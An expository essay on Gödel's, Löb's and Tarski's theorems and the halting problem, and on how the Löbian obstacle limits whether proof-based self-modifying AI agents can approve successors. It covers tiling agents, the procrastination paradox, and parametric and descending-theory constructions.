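# Do Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit how far learning agents can trust themselves?

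## What do the theorems of Gödel, Löb, Tarski and Turing say?

Between 1931 and 1955, Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski, Alan Turing, Martin Löb and others proved a family of theorems about the limits of formal reasoning, especially reasoning about itself. These theorems bear on artificial intelligence because an agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to take over its work, has to judge whether reasoning like its own is reliable, and a consistent proof system with enough arithmetic cannot certify its own reliability. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of similar agents, and found a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong replied the same year that agents who reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle. Demski, Hsia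 and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that he did not go on to show that such agents would keep their own design. A reader of *Strange Loops*, an essay that applies Gödel's and Löb's results to AI, asked why a flaw in the demand for perfect accuracy should trouble real agents, including people, when they get by with rough models of themselves.

Self-trust is an agent's acceptance that what it concludes, or will conclude later, is true or probably true. Some writers set a stricter standard. In the deterministic setting of LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, for example, trust requires a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. A successor is a later version of an agent, or a new agent it builds, that acts in its place. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description for research on self-modification, predecessor and successor are usually the same agent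 at two different times. A bounded learning agent has limited computation, forms beliefs from data and revises them. Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the classical theorems describe systems with unlimited resources for writing and checking proofs, while real systems have limited memory and processing.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

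A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. A program must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules, so a program can also check any proposed proof. Logicians call such a system computably axiomatised. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, together with induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every natural number. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is much weaker, with seven axioms and no induction.

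A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including false ones.

Proofs are strings of symbols, and Gödel replaced the strings with numbers. *Strange Loops* illustrates this with a toy system of Douglas Hofstadter's whose strings contain only the letters M, I and U. With 3 for M, 1 for I and 0 for U, MIU becomes 310. One rule allows adding a U to any string that ends in I. In numbers, the rule allows multiplying any number that ends in 1 by ten, so 31 becomes 310. A statement about which strings the system can produce therefore becomes a statement about which numbers can be reached by arithmetic rules.

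For a serious system the arithmetic is messier, but the principle is the same. A program can check whether the number x codes a proof of the statement with code y, and even Q can verify or refute each particular case. The sentence □φ, read "φ is provable", abbreviates "some number codes a proof of φ". Everything later depends on an asymmetry between proving □φ and proving ¬□φ. If φ has a proof, the system can prove □φ by exhibiting the number that codes it. But if φ has no proof, the system may be unable to prove the general statement ¬□φ, even though it can confirm of each number in turn that it doesn't code a proof of φ.

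### The diagonal lemma and incompleteness

Write F ⊢ φ for "F proves φ", and ⌜D⌝ for the numeral that names the code of D. The diagonal lemma holds for any formal system F that contains Q. For every formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

F ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The proof of the diagonal lemma in Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, uses the fact that a program working on codes can put a number into a formula. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting x into the formula with code x has property A". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). By the definition of B, D holds exactly if the sentence that results from putting k into the formula with code k has property A. The formula with code k is B(x), so that sentence is D itself, and D holds exactly if D has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia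 of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* advises caution with the popular description of D as a sentence that talks about itself, since the lemma shows only that two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they have the same meaning.

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, if F is consistent, computably axiomatised and contains Q, then some sentence in F's language is neither provable nor refutable in F. (Whether a trained neural network, which has no list of axioms, satisfies anything like these three assumptions is a separate question.) Gödel applied the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable" to get a sentence G with F ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose F proved G. Then F would also prove □G, because the proof can be checked in F, and the equivalence would yield ¬□G, so F would be inconsistent. Suppose instead that F proved ¬G, and hence □G.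 Since F is consistent, no number codes a proof of G, and F proves this for each number separately, yet □G states that some number does code one. A consistent F could still have this defect, so Gödel had to assume that it doesn't. Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a more elaborate sentence.

The theorem needs all its assumptions. The arithmetic of addition alone, Tarski's axioms for the real numbers and his axioms for Euclidean geometry are all complete, meaning that each theory proves or refutes every statement in its language. G is unprovable in F, but a system that adds G as an axiom proves it in one line, so the theorem does not exhibit truths that nobody can ever prove. The new system does, however, have an unprovable sentence of its own.

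The second incompleteness theorem concerns the sentence ¬□⊥, which expresses that F is consistent (⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1). If F is consistent, computably axiomatised and contains somewhat more arithmetic than Q (PA has more than enough), then F does not prove ¬□⊥. Gödel sketched the reason. The first half of the argument about G can be formalised in F, so F ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G. If F also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

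The theorem rules out proving a strong system's consistency from weaker premises than the system already contains, which David Hilbert had hoped to do. It still allows consistency proofs from other premises, and Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 using a form of induction that PA lacks. A proof within PA that PA is consistent would have reassured no one, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. The theorem also yields an example of a system that is consistent but unsound, which is PA with the added axiom □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction. PA cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent, even though the axiom is false.

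J. R. Lucas claimed in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds to be more than machines, because a person can see that G is true but the machine cannot prove it. Most logicians reject the argument. A person can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F proves that conditional too. Someone who cannot tell whether F is consistent has no advantage over F.

### Löb's theorem

The usual proof of the second theorem requires □ to satisfy three derivability conditions, which Löb put into their present form in 1955:

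- (D1) If F ⊢ φ, then F ⊢ □φ.
- (D2) F ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (D3) F ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because F can verify any given proof. It is a rule about what F proves and differs from the sentence φ → □φ, which is false whenever φ is true but unprovable. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ with one more line. D3 is D1 formalized inside F, and it takes the most work to prove. For PA, the proof takes about a dozen pages, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

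An agent that relies on F would presumably like F to prove that F is sound. No single sentence of F's language can express this, as Tarski's theorem (below) explains. F can express the soundness schema, which is the family of statements □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), one for each sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, F can prove one of these statements only if it can prove φ itself. In symbols, if F ⊢ □φ → φ, then F ⊢ φ.

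The proof follows the pattern of an old paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable". The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable, then φ", gives a sentence ψ that takes the place of S. F then proves each of the following lines.

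1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from 4 by D2.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □ψ → φ, from 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from 10 by D1.
12. φ, from 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 can be derived for any φ. Only line 8 uses the assumption, which allows the step from "φ is provable" to φ. In the paradox, that step needed no assumption.

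The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. When φ is ⊥, the soundness schema gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because a system that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for every ψ. So F proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, and the conditional is then of no use. For example, Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches 0, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. By Löb's theorem, PA also cannot prove that *if* PA had a proof of Goodstein's theorem, the theorem would be true. Anyone who accepts the axioms of PA as true accepts that claim, and it is correct, as is every other instance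 of □φ → φ for PA, if PA is sound. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own soundness and gives no reason to doubt that soundness. But an agent that accepts only what F proves cannot establish self-trust in any case where it would help. This leads almost directly to the Löbian obstacle, the agent's inability to approve a successor that relies on F.

The twelve lines work for any reading of □ that satisfies D1 to D3, so the theorem can limit belief as well as proof. *The Unprovability of Consistency* reads □φ as "φ follows in PA from the mathematical statements I believe", for a believer whose beliefs are consistent with PA and whose list of beliefs a program could check. Suppose the believer can also verify what is on the list. She will feel sure that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from her beliefs. But "it does not follow" implies "if it follows, it is true", which is an instance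 of the schema, so by Löb's theorem she can be committed to "it does not follow" only if 1 + 1 = 3 does follow.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that S4, S5 and KD45, standard logics of knowledge and belief that are widely used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once their language admits self-referential sentences. S4 and S5 contain □φ → φ for every φ, because whatever one knows is true. KD45 requires only that one not believe a contradiction, but this is the instance □⊥ → ⊥ of the same schema, and that one instance is enough to produce the inconsistency. The paper also offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem, so reflection alone does not cause it. The inconsistency arises when belief is all-or-nothing, closed under deduction, fully open to introspection and also endorses its own correctness. A theorem prover fits that description,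 but it is much less clear that a system does if it learns from data and holds most of its opinions with less than certainty.

### Truth, halting and the behaviour of programs

Tarski's theorem applies to any consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma. It says that F's language contains no formula Tr(x) such that F ⊢ Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. The proof uses the liar paradox. If there were such a formula, applying the diagonal lemma to ¬Tr(x) would give a sentence L with F ⊢ L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), which contradicts F ⊢ Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. This is why "everything provable is true" has to be expressed in F as a schema, with one instance for each sentence φ, instead of as a single sentence. Gödel reached a version of the theorem in 1930, while working toward his incompleteness theorems. A richer language can define truth in arithmetic, but it can't define its own truth.

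The halting problem is to find a procedure that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. No such procedure exists. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the familiar argument. If there were such a procedure, we could write a program q that takes a program p as input, uses the procedure to find out whether p would halt when given p itself, and then loops forever if p would halt and stops if it would not. Given q as input, q would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

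Almost every textbook credits the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in it. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved it undecidable whether a machine keeps producing digits forever and whether it ever prints a given symbol. The self-referential argument appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis coined the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing problem and the halting problem are easy to translate into each other.

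Incompleteness follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. If a sound, computably axiomatised formal system settled every question of the form "does p halt on x?", a program could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until an answer appeared. So every such system leaves some of these questions open.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. He considered properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which inputs it halts on and with what outputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof shows that such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Suppose that programs that never halt lack the property and that some program g has it. (If programs that never halt have the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.) To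 find out whether p halts on x, we can write a program that first runs p on x and then behaves like g. This program has the property exactly if p halts on x. Rice's theorem covers the property "never outputs a forbidden command", so it often comes up when people propose to verify that an AI system is safe.

But each of these results rules out a single method that is right about *every* case. Methods that are right about nearly all the cases anyone cares about can still exist. For example, work on Diophantine equations by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and, in 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no general procedure determines whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yet it is easy to check that x² + y² = 3 has none and that x² + y² = 2 has four. Likewise, a program whose only loops run a number of times fixed in advance always halts, and a checker can recognise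 such programs from their text. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, or to what a program does in its first million steps, which one can find out by running it.

The halting argument doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "don't know", because when it gives that answer about q, q has no verdict to contradict. The theorems don't determine how often such a checker would have to answer this way. That depends on which programs it is given, and an agent that builds its own successor can choose a design that is easy to check.

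## Why can an agent that acts only on proofs not trust an equal successor?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a mathematical model of an agent that rewrites itself many times and keeps the same goal throughout. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky (2016) compares the successive agents to repeating tiles on a plane, because each one builds a successor very similar to itself. A design tiles if an agent with that design would not choose to change it in its successors. In the most straightforward version of the model, the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, which should be the easiest successor to approve.

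### The derivation

The agent in the model has a goal, some possible actions and a formal system T, which contains PA and whatever else the agent needs to describe its surroundings. An action is good if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters, and φ(b) means "action b is good". The agent does b only after finding a proof of φ(b) in T. If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which the model assumes is harmless.

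The agent could build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T, and leave the rest of the work to it. The rule applies to this action too, so the agent must first prove that building the successor is good. Since the successor affects the world only through its actions, it is enough to prove that all of them will be good. The natural proof has three lines.

1. For every action b, if the successor does b, then □φ(b).
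2. For every action b, if □φ(b), then φ(b).
3. For every action b, if the successor does b, then φ(b).

The agent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's program and seeing that the motors run only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. The agent needs line 3, which follows from lines 1 and 2. But line 2 is the soundness schema for T, applied to sentences about good actions, and T cannot prove it unless T already proves that every action is good. Let χ be "every action is good" and suppose that T proves line 2. T can also prove that if χ has a proof, then so does φ(b) for each b, since each φ(b) is an instance of χ. Together with line 2, this lets T prove □χ → χ, so by Löb's theorem T proves χ. The agent could then prove any action good, including the worst one, so its rule of acting only on proofs would not exclude any action.

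This is the Löbian obstacle, which an example with a single action illustrates. Suppose the successor controls one valve on a water tank and opens it if and only if it finds a proof in T that opening it is good. Let φ be "opening the valve is good", and let □φ mean that T proves φ. The agent wants to prove that if the successor opens the valve, then φ is true. Since the successor opens the valve exactly if □φ, the agent must prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T proves φ, in which case the agent could have opened the valve itself. If T does not prove φ, it contains no proof that the successor is safe.

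If the agent's designers believe that T is sound, they also believe line 2 and can conclude that the successor will do only good things. They presumably reasoned this way about the first agent before they switched it on, but the agent cannot reason this way about its successor.

The successor in the model already proves each action safe before taking it (line 1), so adding that requirement, as newcomers to the problem often suggest, would change nothing. The difficulty is in inferring that the successor will be right from the fact that it will have a proof.

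### Why the agent cannot check each action

The difficulty disappears once the successor has found a proof. The successor can show the proof to the agent that built it, which can check each step in T and conclude φ(b) without assuming that T is sound. This works as long as the older agent remains to approve every action. But an agent that replaces its own program will not be there to check later proofs, so it must approve its successor before those proofs exist.

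The agent could try to predict what its successor will do, but the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, requires it to be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where Yudkowsky and Herreshoff developed their model, made this principle part of its research programme. MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that an agent able to predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are, so it has to reason about them more abstractly.

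Chess programs show the difference between predicting a successor's moves and trusting them. Suppose a program that looks six moves ahead builds a weaker one that looks three moves ahead. The builder doesn't need to trust its successor, because it can run the three-move search itself and judge the resulting move with its own deeper search. If the successor looks twelve moves ahead, the builder can't do this in the time a game allows. It may still have good reasons to expect the successor to win, for example that it follows the same rules, scores positions in the same way and searches further. IBM's programmers were in this position when they ran Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov. According to the LessWrong article *Vingean reflection*, they did not know which moves the program would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games and could conclude from this that it would be trying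 to win.

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the second in 1997, so its programmers' confidence was well short of proof. The example shows that people can reasonably trust a machine without being able to predict what it will do, but it gives no reason to think a formal proof could supply that trust.

A builder can't predict everything its successor will do, mostly because it lacks the time. Someone with enough paper and enough centuries could work through Deep Blue's program by hand. The successor will also respond to things the builder hasn't seen yet, so to check its actions one by one, the builder would have to go through every situation the successor might meet.

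In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, the principle restricts the form of the proof. The agent may reason about "every action b that the successor takes", but not about a particular action it has predicted, so line 2 has to be general. Some general claims about an unpredictable program are still easy to prove. The builder of the twelve-move program can prove that the program never makes an illegal move by showing that its move generator lists only legal moves. That proof relies on the rules of chess and the text of the program, not on the soundness of T. The obstacle arises when the only reason to think an action good is that the successor will have proved it good in T.

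### Agents that are uncertain about the world

In this model, a goal is either achieved or not, and the agent cannot express doubt about its surroundings. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) dropped both simplifications in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* and met the same obstacle.

The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trustworthy component, called the suggester, tries to improve on it. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof, in the formal theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes) as the fallback. If a verifier confirms that the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well in expectation as its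 fallback policy, because it departs from the policy only when T proves that the new action has at least as much expected utility.

The suggester may propose that the agent rewrite itself as a new agent of the same kind, with its own suggester and its own fallback. To prove this acceptable, the agent needs to know what the rewrite does and that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, both of which Fallenstein and Soares grant it as facts about the environment. It also needs to prove that the new agent will do at least as well as the new fallback. The argument for this is the one just given, which depends on believing the theorems of T. If T could prove the instances of its own soundness that the argument uses, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that no action is ever worse than the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. If T is ZFC, the standard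 axioms of set theory, the proof fails and the agent does not rewrite itself.

The agent can assign any probabilities to events in the world and still be unable to trust an equal successor. It accepts an action only if it has a proof about those probabilities, and Löb's theorem applies to the proof.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design, has the same problem. It is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. They also find that it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than not rewriting. If it does not rewrite, it remains a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine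 might verify a proof in favour of any policy, including, by luck, the best one there is. This is unlikely, but an agent that acts only on proofs cannot dismiss a possibility because it is unlikely.

### A descending series of theories

The designers believe that T is sound, so they could try giving the agent this belief as an axiom. Adding the soundness schema for T to T gives a stronger system that can prove T's soundness but not its own. With the diagonal lemma, they could even write a system whose axioms include its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, any such system is inconsistent, so an agent that used it could prove every action good. Fallenstein and Soares also describe how full trust can go wrong in practice, when an agent never presses a button because it always trusts its later self to press it.

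Adding trust in a weaker system works for a while. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the statement that Tₙ is consistent. Suppose an agent that uses T₃ is considering a successor that uses T₂. The goal is to keep the water tank from ever overflowing, and the agent describes the tank with a computation that gives the water level minute by minute.

If T₂ proved it safe to open the valve, but the tank would in fact overflow at minute 500, then T₂ would be inconsistent. Computing the first 500 minutes would show the overflow, and T₂ can prove the result of any finished computation, so T₂ would also prove that opening the valve is *not* safe. The agent can carry out this argument in T₃, which has the consistency of T₂ as an axiom. The agent therefore concludes that if T₂ proves the valve safe to open, then it is safe, and approves the successor.

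By the same argument, the successor can approve a third agent that uses T₁, and the third can approve a fourth that uses T₀. The fourth agent can still operate the valve whenever PA proves that doing so is safe, but it can't approve a fifth agent that relies on PA. Each new agent lacks the axiom that its builder used to approve it, so the original agent can be replaced only three times.

Consistency statements are enough here because a finite computation would reveal any overflow, but not if the goal is that the tank *eventually* fills up. A consistent system, such as PA with the false axiom □⊥ added, can prove that a search will succeed when it never will. For such goals, each theory needs the full soundness schema for the theory below it. Fallenstein and Soares build their series this way, starting from ZFC, and note that an agent using T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times.

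With soundness schemas, successors also lose the ability to prove some theorems of ordinary mathematics. For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0, and PA can prove that it has all these proofs. PA together with its soundness schema, in the general form of line 2, therefore proves Goodstein's theorem for all starting numbers. An agent with this stronger theory could use the theorem in its plans, but would then have to hand over to a successor that cannot prove it.

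Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't solve the problem either. Let T_ω be the system that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest. An agent with T_ω can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, but once it chooses n, the successor has only n replacements left. Logicians can extend the series beyond T_ω by numbering the theories with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so an agent that moves down the series still runs out of replacements.

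A finite stock could still be very large, since a designer needs only a few lines to define the billionth theory in the series. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that leaves its program unchanged as choosing an identical successor, so in their model ordinary activity would use up levels too. At one decision per second, a billion levels would last about 32 years, which is long enough for many jobs. They do not find the solution "particularly satisfactory", and the best reason to agree is that an agent can trust only successors with weaker theories, while self-improvement is meant to produce successors that reason at least as well as their makers. An upgrade to a stronger system S is no easier to approve than a copy, because if T proves that S contains all of T, then a proof in T that S is sound would also prove that T is sound. Two agents that work side by side with the same theory cannot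 trust each other either.

### What the obstacle depends on

The derivation applies when the agent acts only on proofs in a fixed system T, which is consistent, computably axiomatised and strong enough to satisfy the derivability conditions. The successor must use T, or a system that T can prove to contain T, and be free to search for proofs of any length. The derivation also requires that the agent has no better argument for the successor's safety than that the successor acts on proofs. If any of these assumptions fails, the derivation no longer applies, but the agent still may not be able to trust its successor.

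This is no reason to doubt T. If T is sound, the successor that the agent refuses to build would have done only good things. The agent can still approve some safe successors, such as a simple controller whose every response it has checked, or an agent with a theory further down the series. But it is too cautious, so it misses improvements and keeps to its fallback. That is much better than approving a dangerous successor, but it would be a serious handicap for a machine that is supposed to improve itself.

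How much this obstacle matters for real machines depends mainly on whether they act only on proofs. MIRI considered it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended the model as the best one then available for reasoning abstractly about successors. Fallenstein and Soares give two more reasons to study it. First, formal logic suits reasoning about source code, though not about the physical world, so a self-improving system would probably use it when it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version. This is plausible, but the obstacle stops only agents that never act without a proof, not those that sometimes seek one. Second, they expect similar problems in frameworks that do not use proofs, and cite a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead and still allows an agent to put off its task forever.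 One such system is too little evidence to settle the matter for agents that learn. Even an agent that insists on proofs can approve a successor whose theory is as strong as its own in some constructions from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own paper, though all of these have odd side effects.

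## Can an agent keep relying on proofs and still trust its successors?

An agent whose theory contained its own soundness schema could approve any equal successor, but such a theory is inconsistent. The procrastination paradox, an informal example from Fallenstein and Soares, shows why that much trust would be a mistake anyway.

### A button that nobody presses

Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed, at any time. Each minute the agent either presses the button or does nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice a minute later. Its rule lets it do nothing if it can prove that the button will be pressed anyway. So it reasons: "Suppose I do nothing now. In a minute, I will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later. Whatever I prove is true, so the button gets pressed in both cases, and I don't need to press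 it now." It does nothing. It repeats this reasoning every minute, so the button is never pressed.

At each step of this argument, an agent leaves the button to its successor, and no step establishes which agent finally presses it, so the argument is like an induction with no base case. A deadline would supply one. If the button had to be pressed by minute 60, the agent at minute 60 would have no successor to rely on and would press it, so the agent at minute 59 could safely leave it to its successor.

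An agent that uses ZFC cannot take the step "whatever I prove is true", which is the soundness schema, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A good repair has to let the agent hand over the water tank, which should never overflow, without also letting it put off pressing the button forever.

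### Trust that shrinks by one minute

In the parametric construction from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, every agent uses the same theory, but trusts it slightly less than fully. A simplified version adds a symbol K to the language of PA. K stands for a natural number, and the axioms leave open which one. The theory P consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

if K > 0 and P proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).

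The diagonal lemma allows the axioms of P to mention P, and φ may also mention an action. If P proves that the tank will not overflow in the next K minutes, the agent may conclude only that the tank will not overflow in the next K − 1 minutes, and only if K is not 0.

Suppose the agent acts only when P proves that the action keeps the tank from overflowing for the next K minutes. It considers building a successor that takes over in one minute and follows the same rule with the same P. If K is 0, there is nothing to prove. If K is greater than 0, P will have proved the successor's action safe for K minutes from the handover, so the agent can conclude that the action is safe for K − 1 of those minutes. The agent can itself check the minute before the handover, which makes K minutes in total. So P proves that building the successor is safe for K minutes, and the agent may build it. The successor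 can approve a third agent in the same way, and the series can continue indefinitely.

P is also sound, whatever number K stands for. If K is 0, the extra axioms are trivially true, so all theorems of P are true. If K is 1, the extra axioms are true as long as whatever P proves about K is true of 0, which we have just shown. The same argument then covers 2, 3 and every later number. So if an agent proves that the tank is safe for K minutes, the tank is safe for any number of minutes and never overflows. The agent can't draw this conclusion itself. If P could prove even that K > 0, its axioms would give it the ordinary soundness schema for every sentence that doesn't mention K, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

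The agent also presses the button. To leave the pressing to a successor, it would have to prove that the button will be pressed within K minutes. It can't prove this if it waits, because K might be 0, in which case the button has to be pressed now.

This approach requires a goal that can fail only at a definite time. Meeting a deadline qualifies, because an agent misses it at a particular minute, but "the tank fills up eventually" does not. The agent also trusts later agents more than it trusts its colleagues. If another agent reports a proof in P that opening the valve *now* is safe for K minutes, the first agent can conclude only that it is safe for K − 1 minutes. No minute has passed to make up the difference, so under its rule, it can't open the valve until it has checked the proof itself.

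### An infinite descent

The series of theories in the previous section ran out when it reached PA. A series with no lowest theory would avoid this. Suppose the theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on all contain PA, and each proves the next one consistent. An agent that uses U₀ could then build a successor that uses U₁, which could build one that uses U₂, without end.

The obvious way to get such a series is to define each Uₙ as PA plus the statement that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, but every theory defined this way is inconsistent. The definition is circular, since each theory refers to the next, but Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents Will Sawin's proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

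To see why, let S be the statement "at least one Uₖ is consistent". In PA plus S, we can argue as follows. Some Uₖ is consistent. It contains PA, and it proves S because it proves that Uₖ₊₁ is consistent. Since this consistent theory includes everything in PA plus S, PA plus S is also consistent. PA plus S therefore proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. This means that PA refutes S, and every Uₖ is inconsistent.

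The argument assumes that PA can prove, as one general statement, that each theory in the series proves the next one consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the full answer. No program can list a series of consistent theories for which PA proves this statement. Without that requirement, a program can list a series of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent.

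Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives a short example that she and Paul Christiano worked out at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. In her series, Uₙ is PA plus one axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can check whether n codes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, the check always shows that n doesn't, and Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA can't prove that no n codes such a proof, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. This blocks the argument about S.

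The proof that these theories are consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. Then the extra axiom of Uₙ has no effect, and Uₙ is just PA. Going back up the series, Uₙ₋₁ is PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on up to U₀, which is PA with n successive consistency statements added. ZFC proves that any such theory is consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then U₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if U₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If U₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it is, and would therefore prove its own consistency, so ZFC would be inconsistent. Anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent should therefore believe that U₀ is. The later theories are consistent as well, because if Uₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Uₙ would prove both that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.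 And since Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, the axiom that Uₙ adds to PA is true, so Uₙ is sound.

For goals like the water tank's, a proof that the next theory is consistent is again enough. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", provided a computer could in principle simulate the world. Her agents can have infinitely many successors, whose theories lose very little strength. Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Uₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and ordinals can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on all the theories are equally strong by this measure. Fallenstein conjectures that they are all as strong as PA from the start.

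Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise expected utility, as long as utility in the distant future counts for less and less. The total utility of a policy is then an infinite sum, but after any finite time the agent knows the most that the rest could add. It can replace "this action is at least as good as the fallback" with a claim about all finite times, each case of which it can check by calculation. This works if the utilities and discount factors are computable fractions. Discounting also deals with the button, because every minute of delay lowers the total utility. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one commenter proposes discounting as a remedy but is not sure it is what we want. Discounting implies that a wonderful civilisation that lasts for some finite time and then dies out is almost as good as one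 that never ends.

### Why full soundness is too much to ask

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe an infinite series of theories, each of which proves the full soundness schema for the next. These theories are consistent, but Fallenstein points out that they are unsound, meaning that they prove false statements about the ordinary numbers. This is unavoidable. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that any infinite series of this kind has only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

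A series of theories by the logician Albert Visser, which Łełyk and Walsh reproduce in a slightly different form, shows how this comes about. Each theory has the soundness schema for the next, unless one of the numbers up to its own place in the series codes a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). Every theory in the series proves that ZF is inconsistent. The first can prove it because the second does and the first can use what the second proves. The second relies in the same way on the third, and so on, and Löb's theorem turns this circular reasoning into an actual proof. If ZF is consistent, no contradiction ever turns up, and finding one is always left to a later theory, just as pressing the button is always left to a later agent.

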